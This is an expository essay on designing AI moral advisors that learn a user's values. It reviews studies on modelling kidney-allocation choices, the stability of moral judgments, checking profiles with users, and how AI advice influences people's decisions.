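A simple weighted sum mispredicts this participant's choices. Suppose patient A has two dependents and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has one dependent and would gain 12 years. Since both have dependents, the participant would choose B for the extra two years. If the program has learned a weight of 1 per dependent and 0.2 per year, it predicts A, because the second dependent adds 1 to A's score and the two extra years add only 0.4 to B's. Replacing the number of dependents with "has dependents, yes or no" could avoid the mistake, but the program first has to detect that this person uses a threshold.

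Other participants said that the importance of one feature depended on another. Two of them cared about a patient's children only if the children were young or the patient was young enough for that to be likely. Another said that waiting time mattered more in one comparison because the patients were closer in other respects. This last remark is compatible with fixed weights. If waiting time always adds 1 to a patient's score, it doesn't change the choice when the other features favor the other patient by 3, but it does when they favor that patient by 0.2. The participant may have been describing how often waiting time changes the choice, rather than a change in its weight.

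Four participants changed their minds about which features mattered. One had ruled out a patient's working hours after the transplant as a factor, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure about their judgments, and some said more information about the patients could change their decision. A program given only the final choices would treat all the choices as equally firm.

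These accounts are limited evidence, since the reasons people give may not be their actual reasons. The researchers also chose difficult comparisons on purpose, taking two of the three from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. Easier cases might have produced less hesitation.

### Trees, ordered rules and edited criteria

A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of questions. The first question might be whether only one patient has dependents. If so, that patient gets the kidney, and if not, the next question is which patient would live longer. Each branch can use different criteria, so a tree can represent someone who cares about dependents only when the patient is young.

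The drawback of trees is that each question divides the data. A tree with three questions in a row can have eight endings, so a person's 20 answers average two and a half per ending, and one mistaken answer can decide what the program does in an eighth of all cases. Trees also represent gradual trade-offs between criteria poorly, because they can only approximate them in steps.

An ordered rule is simpler. The program compares the options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only if the first doesn't decide between them. One interviewee put years of life first and considered dependents only when the years were close.

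Learning the order takes few answers. Five criteria can be ranked in 120 ways, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so seven well-chosen answers could be enough if the person makes no mistakes. The program needs more answers to learn what counts as "close" for each criterion. But a fixed order is rigid, because the lower criteria can never outweigh the top one, even together. A pharmacist who put legality first would refuse the heart medicine however ill the customer was.

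Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested a compromise between weights and rules. Their model first edits each criterion, for instance by treating one and two dependents alike, and then adds up the results. It can also let one criterion change how the others count. The researchers fitted this model and several others to each person separately, using 70 per cent of the person's kidney choices to predict the rest. One study had 15 people with about 383 usable answers each, and the other had 40 people with about 330 each. They also invented five people who followed rules like those from the interviews, such as counting how many features favour each patient or going through the features in order. These are the percentages of choices that three of the methods predicted correctly:

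| Method | First study | Second study | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Edited criteria, then a sum | 90 | 90 | 89 |

The weighted sum predicted real people's choices almost as well as the more elaborate model, despite what people had said about thresholds in the interviews. One reason may be that nearly every feature in these studies had only three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependents. With so few values, a straight line is a fairly close approximation. Decision trees did clearly worse even with more than 200 answers to learn from, and few users of an advisor would answer that many questions.

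Two models can predict a person's choices about equally well and still describe that person differently. For one participant, the weighted sum predicted 76 per cent of choices and gave the most weight to dependents and drinking. The model with edited criteria predicted 78 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. It also gave a second dependent almost no weight, and counted years of life only when the patient had no dependents. If this is right, an advisor using the weighted sum would sometimes favour a patient with dependents because of the years they would gain, which this participant would ignore. The accuracy figures can't show which description is correct, but the program could ask the participant to choose between two patients with dependents who differ only in the years they would gain.

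Learning the extra detail takes more data. With four criteria that each have three values, a weighted sum has four numbers to estimate, and separate edits for each criterion require eight. If one criterion can also change the effect of the other three, there are about 20. Cousins and colleagues reduce the data needed by assuming that more of a feature always counts in the same direction and by discouraging large differences between the edits. For the invented people, their model reached high accuracy with fewer answers than competing models needed. An advisor with only 20 answers could sensibly start with a weighted sum, using a yes-or-no criterion wherever the user has described a threshold in conversation.

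### Letting people say they cannot decide

The logistic model gives a probability of 0.5 whenever the weighted differences cancel out, whether the person is torn or indifferent. Flanigan and Si searched the 20 kidney interview transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three comparisons. The deliberately difficult cases probably explain part of this indecision.

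Forcing an undecided person to choose can distort the estimated weights. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with five weights that added up to 1. When undecided, they followed their most important criterion that favoured one option. The program then overestimated the top weight for 38 of the 40, by 0.13 on average. In another version, undecided people chose the patient most like themselves, and the estimated weights shifted towards their own characteristics.

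The distorted weights still usually led to good choices. On average, those choices lost between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the value at stake, depending on how people resolved their indecision. In the worst case the program could find, the loss was between 17 and 39 per cent. An advisor's user may ask about such a case, and she will also read the weights as a description of herself.

Allowing "I can't decide" as an answer gives the program more information. If the man with the business plan criticises it, his answer shows that twice his honesty weight is probably greater than his weight for sparing feelings. If he is undecided, his answer shows that the two are roughly equal, which narrows down the weights much more. In one set of simulations, a program that used the undecided answers had nearly correct weights after about 25 questions, while a program that discarded them was still far off after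 100. Even when forced choices followed the logistic model exactly, a third program that received only those choices was also still off after 100 questions, though by less.

Asking whether people were torn or indifferent made almost no difference to how fast the program learned the weights. The distinction still matters for advice, because someone who is indifferent can accept any recommendation, while someone who is torn may want to see both sides. The simulations assumed that people report indecision accurately, but real users may also choose "I can't decide" to avoid the effort of thinking. A program should therefore check whether users give that answer to easy cases.

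### From a weight to a rule

The program has to put the trade-off into words as well as the values, because the man can't work out what to do about the business plan from "you value honesty" and "you value sparing feelings" alone. His weights are 1.2 for honesty and 0.8 for sparing feelings, so honesty prevails unless the difference in hurt feelings is more than one and a half times the difference in honesty. In everyday language, that might become "I tell a friend what is wrong with his plans, unless it would hurt him far more than false praise would mislead him."

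He can recognise or reject this rule, which he could hardly do with the numbers. But "far more" could mean one and a half times or five times, and another program reading the same sentence might choose a different threshold. The rule also leaves out how confident the model is. With an honesty difference of 2, it recommends criticism whether the hurt is 1 point or 2.5 points, although the probability falls from 0.83 to 0.60. If the program gives a firm answer only when the probability is above 0.7 or below 0.3, it should treat any hurt between about 2 and 4 points as uncertain. The rule could then continue, "If he has staked a great deal on the plan, ask me first."

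Some findings can be put into words with less loss. If a model has learned that a second dependent adds no weight, "it matters whether a patient has dependents, but not how many" expresses this completely. This is an advantage of edited criteria over plain weights, even when both predict equally well.

Translating the user's corrections back into weights is harder. The manager who writes a reference for a former employee wanted to leave out the man's past drinking "unless they ask me directly, because I won't lie". Moving honesty from "value" to "prioritize" would make the program favour disclosure in every reference, even when nobody asked. To follow his correction, the program must either add a criterion for whether the employer asked and let it change the weight of honesty, or store his exception as a separate rule and check it before adding up any weights.

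## Checking the rules with the person

Under the rule the manager helped write, he leaves a past problem out of a reference if the person has overcome it, unless the new employer asks directly. He may not judge the next reference that way. The program can check the rule by predicting verdicts it was not given, asking him old questions again, showing him the rule, and looking for cases where the rule gives a result he would not expect.

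### Predicting verdicts the program has not seen

Before it derives any rules, the program sets aside some of the cases the user has judged. It does not use these cases to choose the criteria, the weights or the wording. After deriving the rules, it uses them to predict the user's verdict on each of these cases and counts how often it is right.

The count means little without a comparison, since a program could have guessed most answers in the Exosoul pilot without any profile. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, made the comparison for choices between kidney patients. They trained a separate model for each person and a common model on everyone's answers, using three methods and two datasets. The separate models correctly predicted between 89 and 92 per cent of held-out choices, and the common models between 87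 and 92 per cent. The separate models led in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and trailed by 1 point in the sixth. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models consistently do better, which overstates a small and uneven lead. A profile that predicts 90 per cent of such choices may therefore contain very little that is specific to the person.

Suppose a program holds back 20 cases for testing. It gets 16 right by guessing that the user will answer as most people do, and 17 by using her profile. The two sets of predictions differ on only five cases, where the profile is right on three and the majority's answer on two. Coin flips would do at least as well as the profile on those five half the time. A better test uses new cases on which the profile predicts that she will disagree with most people. If it is right on nine out of ten, luck is a poor explanation,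 because coin flips would do that well only about once in a hundred attempts.

Prediction can also show how much the program lost when it put the user's verdicts into words. The program predicts the same held-out cases twice, once from the written rules and once from the stored verdicts. If the rules predict much worse than the stored verdicts, the rules are missing something she judges by. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind, in which written summaries of people's values kept over 70 per cent of the useful information in their example answers.

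When a language model makes the predictions, some errors may come from the model rather than the rule. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test in which nine models chose between the patients in 14 pairs, then chose again with the patients in the opposite order. One model changed its choice in five pairs, and two never did. These models are now old and had no personal profile to follow, but the check takes little effort. If swapping the options changes the prediction, the designer should fix the model before concluding that the rule is wrong.

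Even a perfect score would not show that the user accepts the rule. The woman who would report a stranger's padded expenses but not a friend's may make that distinction every time, and a program could easily predict it, but she might still be ashamed of treating them differently.

### Asking the same questions again

A prediction can also fail because the user has no settled verdict. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens when people choose between kidney patients. In the larger of their two studies, participants chose between two patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a varying order to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

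Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a given pair of patients that matched their more common choice, so someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80 per cent stable. Average stability was at least 99 per cent for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88 per cent for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in all six pairs.

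People sometimes departed from their usual choice, and careless clicking doesn't explain this well. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over the unusual answers, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. People wavered most when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. A program can therefore ask about a clear case once, but should repeat a close one.

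Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each single-session model learned from about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions. When the researchers invented answers that followed a fixed rule, the single-session models still agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs, so some of the apparent inconsistency in people's answers comes from having too little data.

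People might change their answers because they have thought about the question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs of this. They gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They asked again six to eight days later. Of the ratings, 49 per cent changed, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

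About a week later, 241 of them rated the dilemmas a third time. The odds of switching sides were about five times as high for people who had already switched on that dilemma, and a second switch took them back to the side they started on. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. They accounted for about 19 per cent of the switches, so reflection probably did not cause most of the switching.

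Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney choices. On average, 6 to 20 per cent of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual choice, with more changes on pairs that involved more trade-offs. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and taken a short cut. In the least stable group, people kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal why people change, and that programs need to ask for reasons.

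If the pharmacist says in March that she would supply the heart medicine and in April that she would refuse it, the program should show her both answers and prompt her to explain what changed. She may reply that a customer lied to her last week about having a prescription. People can explain answers they never gave, as the clipboard experiment showed, so the program should check whether her reason affects other cases. If the lie changed her view, her answers should also be stricter for other customers whose stories she can't verify.

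### How accurate a rule can be

Unstable answers limit how well any rule can predict. Suppose that a person who judges the same cases twice repeats 85 per cent of her answers. Assume that each case has a usual answer, that she gives it with the same probability *p* every time, and that the program has no way to know when she will depart from it. Her two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, so

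*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.85,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.92. The best possible rule always predicts her usual answer, and it will be right about 92 per cent of the time.

This calculation treats every case as equally unsettled. If she is certain about 70 per cent of the cases and tosses a coin on the rest, she will also repeat 85 per cent of her answers (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). The best rule would then be right only 85 per cent of the time, because it would match about half of her coin tosses. For other mixtures of settled and unsettled cases with the same repeat rate, the best rule would be right between 85 and 92 per cent of the time.

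Boerstler and colleagues' figures must be read differently because they measure how often a person gives her usual answer. If she does so 85 per cent of the time, rules could match at most 85 per cent of her answers, and she would match her own previous answer only about three quarters of the time.

The ceiling also applies only if her views stay the same. If she permanently changes her mind about 15 per cent of the cases, a rule based on her old answers will still be right only 85 per cent of the time, but one based on her new answers could be right every time.

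*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions of people's answers with people's own consistency. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and language models then predicted their answers to general survey questions. The models were right 60.4 per cent of the time with demographic information alone, 69.4 per cent with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and other survey answers. When people answered the same questions two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Compared with that figure rather than with 100 per cent, the models' best result is quite good, although a model that always predicted each person's usual answer could score above 79.5 per cent. Moral cases may be easier or harder to predict than these questions.

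Some users will always be harder to predict than others. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A designer who sees a low score should therefore check how often the user gives the same answer to a repeated question before rewriting her rules.

### Showing people their rules

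Only the user can decide whether she stands by a rule, so the program has to show it to her. But her approval is weaker evidence that the rule describes how she judges, as Wojtowicz and colleagues showed with edited profiles. A statement like "I value honesty, but I try not to hurt people" would suit almost anyone, and people readily accept such general descriptions as personal, which psychologists call the Barnum effect.

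Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, studied how people review a profile of themselves, though the profile covered how they communicate at work, not their morals. A language model read the meeting transcripts and chats of 20 employees and rated each person on statements such as "I always have a lot to say". The employees rated themselves on the same statements, then saw both sets of ratings with excerpts from the conversations the model had used. The two sets agreed only moderately, and the model tended to rate people too highly on socially desirable traits.

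The excerpts helped people notice where the profile misdescribed them, so an advice program should show the verdicts behind each rule. But some participants changed their ratings of themselves after reading the profile. If a user agrees with a rule only after seeing it, the program may have persuaded her. It should ask her to state the principle herself before showing her the rule, and keep her statement for comparison.

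Shang and colleagues also asked participants to judge replies written from their profiles, and compared these with generic replies and replies based on the participants' own ratings. They did not include replies based on a colleague's profile, which would have tested whether people could tell their own profile from someone else's.

An advisor can test whether a profile is specific to the user by showing her two unlabelled profiles, her own and that of someone who judged the same cases differently. She rates how well each describes her from 1 to 7. If users give their own profiles 6.1 on average and the other person's 5.9, most of their approval comes from wording that would suit anybody. If the other person's profile averages 3.5 instead, the profiles describe real differences between people.

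To test a single user, the program can pair each of five of her rules with another person's rule on the same subject. If she guessed, she would pick all five of her own about once in 32 attempts. The program should tell her beforehand that some of the rules are not hers, so that she doesn't adopt one by mistake. It should also match the rules in length and tone and use versions she hasn't edited, since she might otherwise recognise her own phrases. Even if she picks all five, she may be choosing rules that describe the person she would like to be, so the program still needs the held-out cases.

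### Looking for surprising results

A rule can fit every case in a questionnaire and still go wrong on an unusual one. The program can search for such cases before the user meets one. For the manager, it might describe a nurse who stole painkillers from patients, has been clean for a year, and is now applying to run a hospital pharmacy. Under his rule, he would leave the theft out unless the hospital asks. If he objects, the rule may need a condition about danger to others or a stricter definition of overcoming a problem.

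The program picks these cases to test the rule with difficult situations, so the number of failures doesn't show how often the rule will fail in ordinary use. A surprising result also doesn't show whether the rule or the manager's reaction is wrong. After thinking about it, he may decide that the nurse deserves the same silence as anyone else.

### When a rule and a judgment clash

Giubilini and Savulescu describe a utilitarian who faces this kind of choice when her advisor tells her to donate half her income. Suppose she earns €40,000 a year after tax. Giving away €20,000 seems to her well beyond her duty.

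She can change her judgment and accept the duty. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research by Horne and colleagues in which people sometimes gave up a moral judgment when they saw that it conflicted with a principle they held. She can also change the rule. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest "easy rescue" utilitarianism, which requires people to do the most good they can without sacrificing too much. She might set that limit at a third of her income. Or she can keep the original rule and add an exception for the money her children need. If they need €14,000, her duty would be half of the remaining €26,000, or €13,000.

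| Her response | Gift this year | Gift after the children leave home |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the duty | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Limit the gift to a third of her income | €13,300 | €13,300 |
| Make an exception for her children's needs | €13,000 | €20,000 |

The limit and the exception lead to almost the same gift now, so the program could not infer from the amount she chooses which one she holds. It has to ask her about the year after the children leave.

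She may also decide to give a third. The program then has to find out whether she thinks a third is right, or thinks half is right but can't bring herself to give it. In the second case the rule should stay as it is, because she is describing how far she falls short of it.

When she accepts the duty or limits its cost, she stays within utilitarianism, so the reflective equilibrium she reaches is narrow. The exception for her children may take her outside utilitarianism, because strict impartiality gives them no special claim on her money. The program could ask whether she would spend €1,000 on her own child's music lessons if the same money would do more good for a stranger's child. If she would, and thinks she should, her real disagreement with utilitarianism is about impartiality rather than the size of the gift, and lowering the gift to a third would only have hidden that disagreement.

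To reach a wide equilibrium, she would also compare utilitarianism with other outlooks. A religious tradition might require her to give a tenth of her income, or €4,000. On a view like Ross's, she has a duty to help strangers, but her promises and her duties to her family can outweigh it. She would look at what each view implies for lying, loyalty and work as well as for charity, and might keep parts of several. This takes far longer than adjusting a percentage. The program also influences the result by choosing which outlooks to present, so it should let her add her own.

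Before she changes anything, the program should ask her about the case again on another day. Reflective equilibrium depends on judgments that a person still holds after a week, and many of the verdicts in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study would not have qualified. If her objection persists and she judges similar cases the same way, she has good reason to revise the rule. If it comes and goes, a rule supported by many firm verdicts should probably stand.

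Exceptions need particular care because a user who resolves every clash by adding one will end up with a profile that recommends whatever they were going to do anyway. The program can ask whether she would accept the same exception from a neighbour who says that his children need a private school and a skiing holiday. If she wouldn't, she should define "need" more strictly.

### Keeping the profile up to date

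The stability studies followed people for only two or three weeks, so they can't support a fixed expiry date such as one year. They do suggest that some people's profiles go out of date faster than others'. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on a single session became less accurate as the least stable group answered more questions. This happened in three of the four sessions tested, and the change was smaller for everyone else. A program should therefore date each rule separately and recheck rules sooner if they are based on close or changeable verdicts.

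Some events should prompt new questions whenever they happen. The giver's exception needs review when her children leave home, and the pharmacist's rules may not suit her if she moves to a hospital. If a person repeatedly rejects advice on one subject, a rule may be out of date or may have been wrong from the start.

A short routine check can catch changes in the user's views that don't follow any obvious event. Every few months, the program could repeat six cases that she has judged before. If she departs from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time, independently in each case, three or more of the six answers will change by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Three or more changes would therefore justify repeating the relevant part of the interview, but a single change would not.

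The program then needs a way to decide which answers to follow. Giving recent answers more weight lets a profile reflect a real change of mind, but also passing moods. Suppose the pharmacist said "supply" eight times and then "refuse" yesterday. If each answer counts half as much as the one after it, yesterday's answer outweighs the other eight combined, but if each counts nine tenths as much, the eight outweigh yesterday's by about five to one.

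Even when a person gives a new answer twice in a row, she may not have changed her mind. If she gives her usual answer to a case 85 per cent of the time, then in about one in eight sets of three she will give one answer followed by the opposite answer twice. Three answers one way followed by three the other way would happen by chance in fewer than one in 200 sets of six. Few users will judge the same case six times, so it is usually quicker to ask the person whether she has changed her mind, and why.

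When a person replaces a rule, the program should store the new rule but keep the old one, with its date and her reason for the change. If she lowers her limit on charitable giving from a third of her income to a tenth in the month she wants to buy a car, she may want to see both figures again a year later.

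## Giving advice from a person's rules

A moral profile records a person's past judgments, and an advisor has to apply it to a new situation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses an everyday example. A woman's best friend, Maya, has spent months planning her own thirtieth birthday party and is anxious about it. Maya has always been there for the woman's big moments, but the woman is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday. She asks whether to go to the party or stay home and prepare.

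### From a profile to a recommendation

Suppose the woman is an accountant, and her profile contains three relevant criteria: standing by friends (weight 1), not letting colleagues down (0.8) and looking after her health (0.4). It also contains a rule she has approved: "If I have promised a friend something, I do it unless someone would get hurt." The program works through five steps:

1. It describes the situation as a set of options and facts.
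2. It finds the rules and criteria that apply.
3. It looks up missing facts or asks for them.
4. It ranks the options by how well they fit the profile.
5. It tells her which of her rules or criteria decided the ranking.

Her message gives only two options, so the program should look for more before it compares them. For example, she could go for two hours and tell Maya beforehand that she has to leave early.

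The rule about promises applies only if she promised to come, and she didn't mention a promise in her message. If she did promise, the rule excludes staying home, and the weights determine only how long she stays at the party. When prompted about this, she says she never promised anything, so all three options remain open.

The program can look up how long the journey takes. Only the accountant knows how much of the presentation is left, and she says that the slides are finished but she hasn't rehearsed. Nobody knows how hurt Maya would be, so the program has to estimate this and should let the accountant correct the estimate. With invented scores from −1 to 1, the options compare like this:

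| Option | Standing by friends (weight 1) | Not letting colleagues down (weight 0.8) | Health (weight 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for the whole evening | 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| Go for two hours | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.58 |
| Stay home and prepare | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.04 |

The program can find out which criteria decided the ranking by removing each one in turn. Staying home comes first if it removes the criterion about friends, and staying the whole evening comes first if it removes the one about colleagues. Removing the one about health doesn't change the top option. The program can then tell her, "You go because you stand by your friends, and you leave early because your colleagues rely on you." A language model could write an equally convincing explanation without this test, but its explanation might have nothing to do with the calculation.

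### A verdict, a list or a question

The program can give three kinds of reply from the same profile. A verdict would be "Go for two hours." A ranked list would put two hours first, the whole evening second and staying home last, with the reasons for and against each. The program could also ask her a question if it needs more information before it can recommend anything.

A verdict makes sense when errors in the profile would not change the result. With these scores, two hours ranks first for any weight on colleagues between 0.28 and 1.49, so the program's estimate of 0.8 could be badly wrong without changing the advice.

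The program should ask a question when the answer could change the result. Suppose the accountant hasn't mentioned how much work is left. If she hasn't started the slides, the scores for colleagues might be −1 for the whole evening, −0.8 for two hours and 1 for staying home. The totals are then 0, 0.02 and 0.12, so staying home comes first. The program therefore needs to ask about the slides before it advises her. It doesn't need to ask whether the journey is tiring, because two hours would still come first even if the journey lowered the health score of both party options by 0.4.

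If she answers that she hasn't started, the three totals are so close that a verdict would be misleading. A ranked list would show her that the profile barely favors one option over another.

A list of options influences the accountant too, because the program chooses which options to include and in what order. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) point out in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* that no system can avoid this, since it has to present its options in some format. An advisor that never suggests leaving early would make it seem that she can only choose between her friend and her job. She can partly protect herself by writing down her own options before she sees the list.

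O'Neill and colleagues also describe a more modest kind of help, which is to remind users of things they care about but tend to overlook. Their example is Flora, who is considering becoming a vegetarian and whose grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. On similar occasions, Flora has regretted not thinking about the cook's feelings. The program could remind her of this and leave the decision to her.

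Every question adds to what the program stores. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know how much a tenant respects property, and someone who wants to know whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. The accountant's employer would also be interested in a record of her dilemma, which contains facts about Maya, who never agreed to use the program. After advising the accountant, the program can delete the details of the situation and keep only a verdict that she wants in her profile.

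### What a value requires in a particular situation

The program has to work out what standing by Maya involves, because the accountant's criterion about friends doesn't specify it. Different answers can support opposite advice. One of the replies Park and colleagues wrote for this dilemma urges the woman to go because Maya needs her. Another is also based on care for Maya but recommends staying home, because an exhausted guest can't be warm or present.

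In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) divide the work into two steps. A model first derives a precept from a value, such as "loyalty here means going to the party", then checks whether the consequences of each option satisfy the precept. They tested 18 language models on moral dilemmas, using values from moral foundations theory. In one part of the test, the models wrote their own reasoning and a separate program, trained on human ratings, judged whether it was sound. The best scores were 80 per cent for deriving precepts and 98 per cent for applying them, and 17 of the 18 models did worse at the first step.

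The program that judged the answers agreed with human raters only about three quarters of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The models tested are also old, and Galatolo and colleagues left out those trained to reason step by step. Current models would probably do much better, but they would still lack information about which meaning of loyalty this accountant has in mind.

A profile that contains only "loyalty: 1" leaves this choice to the model. If the profile also contains her verdict that she would rather turn up tired than not at all, the program has evidence of what she means. Without such evidence, the program should show her the precept it derived before using that precept to score the options.

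### Which advisor people choose

Park and colleagues studied whether people want an advisor to share their decisions, their reasons or both. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each person then read eight dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as care for a friend against personal achievement.

Three advisors replied to each dilemma. If someone scored higher on care for friends than on achievement, the replies about Maya's party were these:

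| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya needs you there | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | Managing both commitments builds your reputation | 29% |
| Shares reasons only | Stay home | Turning up exhausted would not be good for the friendship | 40% |

Participants picked the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. Park and colleagues conclude that people favoured advisors who shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They suggest that people may look for alternatives to their own view, provided the argument appeals to their values.

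But two of the three advisors always made the same recommendation, and the third made the opposite one. If participants ignored the reasons and picked an advisor only for its decision, the two that agreed would split the choices for their shared decision evenly. A 40 per cent preference for the opposite decision would then produce a split of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, almost exactly what the study found.

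The direct comparison also gives little evidence that reasons mattered. The two advisors who recommended the same option for different reasons received 31 and 29 per cent of the choices, a difference that could easily be chance. People may not have noticed that the reasons differed. In an earlier check of the materials, readers compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option and rated the difference in reasons at 3.02 on average, on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons).

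Park and colleagues also never asked participants what they would do themselves, but inferred the "aligned" decision from their questionnaire scores. Someone who scored higher on care for friends therefore counted as favouring the party even if she would have stayed home. The 40 per cent may include many people who chose an advisor because its advice matched what they would have done.

This could be especially common in the four dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success. Most participants (88 per cent) scored higher on concern for others. For them, the advisor that shared only their reasons usually recommended the self-interested option and gave an unselfish reason for it. For example, it recommended taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. People may have liked hearing that they could take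 the better job with a clear conscience. Park and colleagues report that the preference for this advisor was stronger in these dilemmas.

Asking for each person's verdict before showing the replies would have removed much of the uncertainty. A fourth advisor that recommended the opposite decision for the opposite reasons would have allowed a fair test of whether reasons matter.

The clearest result is that people were more willing to consult an advisor than to let one act for them. They considered six new tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 between charities and choosing which job candidates should advance. They refused all three advisors in 12 per cent of cases when they could consult one, and in 38 per cent when the advisor would act for them. In a separate set of tasks, where an advisor would draft a message to a friend for them to edit, they refused in 27 per cent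 of cases. They did not reliably prefer any advisor to the others in these tasks.

People with the strongest priorities were the most reluctant to use an advisor. The third of participants whose scores on the competing values differed most refused to consult any advisor in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for the third whose scores differed least. For drafting, the figures were 41 and 16 per cent. These choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see how the advisors would handle the new tasks, but the results suggest that a user who accepts advice from her profile hasn't necessarily agreed to let the software send the apology. The software should ask for that permission separately.

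### Advice changes judgments with or without reasons

If the program gives the accountant reasons for its advice, she can check whether she agrees with them. But people may follow the advice whatever the reasons are. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read advice for or against pushing him, either with or without a supporting argument. Half of the conditions named ChatGPT as the source, and the rest named "a moral advisor".

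These are the percentages of people who then judged it right to push the stranger:

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78 | 19 |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while adding an argument made no significant difference. Participants did find advice with an argument more plausible. ChatGPT's advice received an average plausibility rating of 3.95 out of 6 with an argument and 3.29 without. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that relieves them of a difficult choice and justify following it afterwards.

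The analysis included only the 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source. This may exaggerate the effect, since people who paid no attention to the advice were more likely to forget it. The study also had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how much each recommendation changed people's views. Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge. The accountant may be harder to sway, because she knows Maya and will have to face her afterwards.

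In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) draw on research into motivated reasoning to predict the opposite problem, that people will follow advice that suits them and reject the rest. They cite experiments in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's verdict depended on whether it matched their moral and political views. Both predictions could be right, since people may accept almost any answer to a question they have no view on but dismiss unwelcome answers on subjects such as immigration or their own spending.

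Either habit would damage a program that learns from how users respond to its advice. Liu and colleagues warn that such a program would come to recommend whatever its users already like. If users accept too much instead, the program will wrongly treat their compliance as evidence that the profile is right. Suppose the accountant would agree with half of the program's recommendations if she judged the cases alone, but accepts 80 per cent after seeing the recommendations. The program will record only the 80 per cent, which gives it no basis for correcting her weights.

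The program could avoid much of this by asking which way she leans before it shows any advice. It can add that answer to her profile and leave out verdicts she gives after reading a recommendation. If she changes her mind, it can ask why. She might say she hadn't thought of leaving early, which would mean the advice gave her a new option without changing her principles.

### Deference and lost skill

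Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would tell the accountant which option best fits her criteria and leave the decision to her. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, object that this encourages people to take a machine's word on moral questions. In their example, Sonja relies on Rahij if he tells her that it's raining, but can see for herself if he points to the window. They call software that expects users to accept its answers an "authority machine", and software that helps users see the answer for themselves an "inspiration machine".

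The difference matters because someone who understands a moral reason can use it again. If the accountant sees why her presence matters to Maya, she can work out what to do when another friend's father dies. If she only follows a recommendation, she will have to consult the program again. Landes and his co-authors add that moral judgment needs practice, and that people who stop using their own judgment leave moral debate to everyone else. If the program stopped working, its users would be no better at judging than before, and perhaps worse.

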